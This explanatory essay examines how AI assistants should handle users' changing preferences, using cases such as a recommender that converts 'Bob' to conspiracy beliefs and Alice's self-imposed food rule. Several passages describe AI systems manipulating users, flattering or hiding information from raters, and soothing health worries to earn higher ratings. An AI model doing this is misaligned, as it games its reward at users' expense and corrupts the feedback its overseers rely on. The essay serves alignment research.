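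| Myopic reward | The person's right now, ignoring the future | Still favors influence that pays at once, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | Those of one view chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the view, and serving it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every view the person could come to hold | Often permits only inaction |

Under the final reward, converting Bob scores well even over a single step, because Bob, once converted, rates his conversion at +100. Carroll and colleagues liken this to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare answers after reading them. A model can do well in such comparisons by flattering its judges or hiding information from them.

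Serving someone's initial view could push them away from it. One example is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will urge him to become a poet, and when he comes to dislike being one, it will urge him to stay. Using the natural shifts reward leads to the same result, because without the AI, Derek would have kept dreaming of being a poet.

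A system that maximizes the myopic reward will serve clickbait, because clickbait earns a high rating immediately and loses the user's trust only later. Planning over a longer horizon fixes this but gives the system time to gain reward from converting Bob.

ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability", is the most cautious of the eight. The AI may follow a policy only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing under every view they could come to hold. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be improved under one view without becoming worse under another. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because the original Bob objects to anything else.

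Another example suggests that no adjustment to such rules will be enough. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to work out. Once energized, though, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give Diana exactly the same ratings as Bob, so any rule that uses only the ratings must treat the two alike. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone therefore needs a reason from outside the model. More accurate ratings might differ, but nothing guarantees they would differ in the right direction.

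### Putting the preferences into the state

Any drift in preferences can be rewritten as a fixed rule applied to a more detailed state. If θ becomes part of the state, a single function R(s, θ, a) covers both versions of Bob, and his values are treated as fixed. An ordinary decision process can then handle the problem.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this either chooses a θ implicitly or leaves the choice open. On the natural reading, the new function evaluates each step using the current θ. That is the real-time reward, the objective that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If θ doesn't have to be the current one, someone still has to choose which θ to use.

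They also prove that any objective can be turned into an ordinary fixed reward by storing the person's whole history in the state and giving a single score at the end. This conversion works equally well for objectives that lead an AI to manipulate Bob and for those that lead it to protect him, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

The fixed function cannot represent how a person in one frame of mind judges what happens to them in another. It assigns a single value, +100, to showing conspiracies to Bob when he is a conspiracy theorist, so it cannot also record the −100 that the original Bob assigns to the same event.

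This omission is harmless for many state-dependent values. On a calm evening, the person in the delivery example might well say that they should order in on busy evenings, and on a busy evening they would agree that they should cook on calm ones. If a person endorses the same plan in every state, it doesn't matter which state's evaluation the assistant uses. But a passing state can also change what someone wants for the same future occasion, as when an office worker chooses a different snack for next week when hungry than when full. The assistant then still has to decide which preference to follow.

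### One request, two mistakes

Another of Carroll and colleagues' examples shows why a correct diagnosis matters. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order her a burger. She may have a passing craving, or she may have changed her mind about how she wants to live.

| Assistant's policy | If it was a craving | If she has changed her mind |
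|---|---|---|
| Drop the rule at once | She loses the protection she set up for exactly this moment | She gets what she wants |
| Never drop the rule | The rule does its job | She can't get the food she wants, for as long as she uses the assistant |
| Drop it if she asks again after breakfast | She misses one burger | She waits one night |

An assistant that mistakes a craving for new values is usually easier to correct than one that makes the opposite mistake, since Alice can restore the rule with one sentence the next morning. If the assistant mistakes new values for a craving, it may count each further complaint as more evidence of craving, and then Alice can't persuade it to lift the rule.

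Waiting until morning works because hunger and its causes come and go quickly. Suppose the assistant initially thinks a craving and a real change of mind are equally likely, and that Alice would repeat the request after breakfast in 10% of cases where it came from a craving and 95% of cases where she had changed her mind. If she repeats it, the chance that she has changed her mind rises to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. Waiting overnight helps much less with a state that lasts for months, such as grief, because Alice will still be grieving at breakfast.

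Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, look at what might happen if many assistants were slow to accept new values. Leaving out the influence of other people, their model of one user and one assistant is

- change in the user's values = α × (assistant's picture of the user − user's values) + w × (values that suit the times − user's values)
- change in the assistant's picture = λ × (user's values − assistant's picture).

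Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them, w is how quickly the user adapts to changes in the world, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates. If the world changes at a steady pace, the user ends up (1/w) × (1 + α/λ) steps behind it. With the paper's default values of w = 0.05 and α = λ = 0.1, the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without the assistant. If the assistant updated one-fifth as fast, the user would be 120 steps behind.

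These figures use no human data, and the model assumes that each period has a correct set of values for people to catch up with, so an assistant that slowed the spread of a foolish fad would appear harmful. Random fluctuations in values are also tiny by default, so the model has no equivalent of a busy month that could mislead an assistant that updates quickly. The model is therefore better at showing the harm of updating too slowly than the harm of updating too quickly, although Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid adjustment could make a system swing back and forth.

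One proposed remedy is "adaptive alignment", in which the assistant influences the user's values less when they are far from the values that suit current conditions. But to measure that distance, the assistant would already have to know what the user ought to value.

### When the assistant causes the change it records

Alice could easily restore her rule only if the assistant did not influence her health concerns in the meantime. In another version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing those concerns leads to higher satisfaction than encouraging healthy meals. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely content with it. In the assistant's records, it looks as if her values changed and the assistant adapted to them.

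Researchers first worried about this with recommender systems. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll and three colleagues, 2022) used simulated users. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, the work inferred from users' histories both their preferences and how those preferences change, and its objective resembled the natural shifts reward, which relies on the preferences people would have had without the system.

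In a later study with real users, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI. They then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with one or the other. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had said they preferred the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whichever they had preferred at first.

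The same team ran a 28-day study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day. The participants' preferences shifted towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal.

These results matter for separating states from values because a passing state can start the process. Someone may turn to a chatbot at 2 a.m. only because their friends are asleep. If the conversation makes them more likely to choose the chatbot at noon, when their friends are awake, a temporary lack of company has changed their preference. That change isn't necessarily value drift. Shi and colleagues suggest that exposure may change how empathic people think AI can be, so a person who always wanted a good listener may simply have learned that a chatbot can be one.

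AI can also change minds in ways most people would welcome. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A ban on all influence would prevent this as well as what happened to Bob.

An assistant's suggestions are part of the user's surroundings, so developers could test their effect by removing them, as with any other state. If an app stops recommending restaurants to a random tenth of its users and their orders fall back to the old level, the recommendations were sustaining the apparent new preference. If orders stay high, the change has outlasted its cause, though it could still be a habit that is slow to fade.

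However, it isn't always clear what taking the AI away would mean, since a news feed has to show something even without the AI. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the neutral option because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it, but they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Better information, better reasons

One old proposal is to serve the preferences a person would have if they were better informed. In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth described an ideal observer who would have to be all-knowing. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested aiming for what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can find out what a person would want under such ideal conditions. Nobody can put a person into a perfect state of mind and ask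 them, and correcting their actual answers for every bias would take a complete theory of human error. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that such a theory can't be derived from the person's behavior alone.

A modest version of this approach is still useful. If Alice dropped her rule because she read that burgers lower blood pressure, the assistant can tell her otherwise and ask again. But if she knows the risks and would rather enjoy her dinners, it has no missing fact to supply, so better information can't resolve real changes in values. If the assistant goes further and follows what it imagines Alice would want over what she says she wants, nobody can tell it when it is wrong.

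Another approach is to ask people for their reasons, as Keswani and colleagues recommend after studying choices between kidney patients. They also suggest presenting more cases to people whose answers remain unsteady, until a view forms. If such a person prefers to think through each case afresh, the AI could follow their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favor reasons, since they think preferences derive from them. They argue that an AI should learn the evaluative concepts people reason with, such as fairness or health, instead of treating preferences as basic. This could help a great deal with Alice. "I've had an awful day" suggests a passing state, "my doctor says I'm fine now" a new belief, and "I'd rather enjoy my sixties than prolong them" a change in values.

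Alice's reasons may be unreliable evidence because she will soon learn which ones get her a burger. People may also misdescribe their own thinking in good faith. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions to rank the facts about patients by importance, and reported differences between these rankings and the weights inferred from their choices. The wording of a question can also affect the answer. For example, people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A reason is better evidence if Alice still gives it when she is in a different mood and the question is worded differently.

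Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also stop treating preferences as the final target. They propose that an AI should meet the standards of its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. This gives a reason to treat Diana and Bob differently, which the ratings in Carroll's model couldn't. People expect a trainer to push them when they're tired, but they don't sign up for a video feed to have their beliefs changed. The proposal works less well for a general-purpose assistant, which may act as a trainer, a waiter and a confidant within the same hour, because there are no agreed standards yet for that combination of roles.

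### Rules for how preferences form

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the premise that AI systems will shape preferences whatever their designers intend. They criticize ParetoUD for making inaction the likely answer in most real situations. They would instead let a system pursue a person's well-being within limits on how it changes them. Their framework represents beliefs separately from preferences, unlike Carroll's θ, and has five requirements:

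- **Inner coherence:** the system shouldn't set a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values against one another.
- **Reflective endorsement:** the person should approve of the course of events when looking back on it.
- **Bounded influence:** preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors behind the person's preferences shouldn't grow.
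- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Bob's case is a good test of these safeguards. Reflective endorsement doesn't protect him, because he looks back on his conversion with pleasure, but epistemic integrity does, provided that the theories are false and the system can tell. If the system instead gives him an obsession with luxury watches, he needn't believe anything false, so his protection depends mainly on the limit on influence.

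As written, that limit is hard to use. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between a person's expected preferences under the AI and under the baseline, then add up that distance over every time step, so a lasting change is counted at each step. If a tutor gives a child a love of reading that lasts 100 weeks, that change counts 50 times as much toward the limit as a two-week craze of the same strength. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline in education, which would fix this case.

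Comparing expected preferences can also miss a system's influence. If a system is equally likely to push someone one point to the left or one point to the right, their expected position doesn't change, so the comparison shows no influence. Comparing the full distribution of possible outcomes would reveal it.

The framework is a sketch without experiments, and Kanwal and Tran leave its baselines, tolerances and measures open. They also acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is wrong for someone whose preferences come from addiction, because leaving them alone may not respect their agency.

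### Asking which self should decide

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, whom Tomašev and colleagues cite, argues that someone whose values change should make decisions using a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. If experts can't say which of a person's selves should have authority, perhaps the person could choose the weights.

The weights are hard to set, as Bob's three steps show. If the original Bob's ratings get weight w and the conspiracy theorist's get 1 − w, showing conspiracies scores 300 − 600w and leaving him alone scores 330w − 300. Leaving him alone therefore scores higher only if the original Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight. If the conspiracy theorist's ratings were half as large, that threshold would fall to about 48%. Nobody knows how to compare the strength of two versions' feelings when both are the same person, so a future self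 could win by exaggerating. It is also strange to give the conspiracy theorist any vote on whether he should come into existence.

Asking a person how much weight each of their selves should get doesn't solve the original problem either, because the present self always gives the answer. Alice clearly told her assistant which self should decide, but later she gave it a different answer.

The assistant would probably do better to ask Alice, when she sets up the rule, what should count as a real change of mind and what to do in the meantime. She might require the same request on two separate mornings, or confirmation from her sister, or have the rule lapse after six months unless she renews it. She would still be bound that evening by terms she set earlier, but she would have a way out that doesn't depend on the assistant's theory of her motives. People are bad at predicting their future behavior,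 so the terms should be short and easy to revise.

Respect for autonomy means that an AI system should ordinarily order a burger for an adult who asks for one. But if she has deliberately asked the system to refuse such requests, always obeying the latest one also overrides a choice of hers, because it leaves her unable to bind herself to anything. A guaranteed way to cancel the arrangement answers much of the objection that refusing her violates her autonomy, and she can still go to the restaurant herself.

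The charge of paternalism is harder to answer in Diana's case. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the tired Diana may be right that she doesn't want to be bothered. Her later gratitude can't justify the nudges by itself, because Bob ends up grateful too. Her consent should come before the nudging starts, so that the nudges can't produce it. The trainer has some license to keep nudging her if she hired it one morning knowing that she would resent it in the evenings, but not if it came preinstalled on her phone.

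Most of these proposals conflict with privacy. To tell a craving from a change of mind, an assistant benefits from knowing when Alice last ate, how she slept and whether she is lonely. The same record shows when she is easiest to sell to. Developers can reduce this risk by storing less. In the delivery example, a single entry per evening, "calm" or "busy", was enough to separate the effect of the person's schedule from their values, and that entry could stay on their own phone. Alice's assistant could ask her whether she has eaten and then forget the answer. Storing less leaves more of her states hidden, so the assistant will make more mistakes about what she wants. People will differ on how many mistakes to accept in exchange for being watched less, so the assistant should let Alice set the limit.
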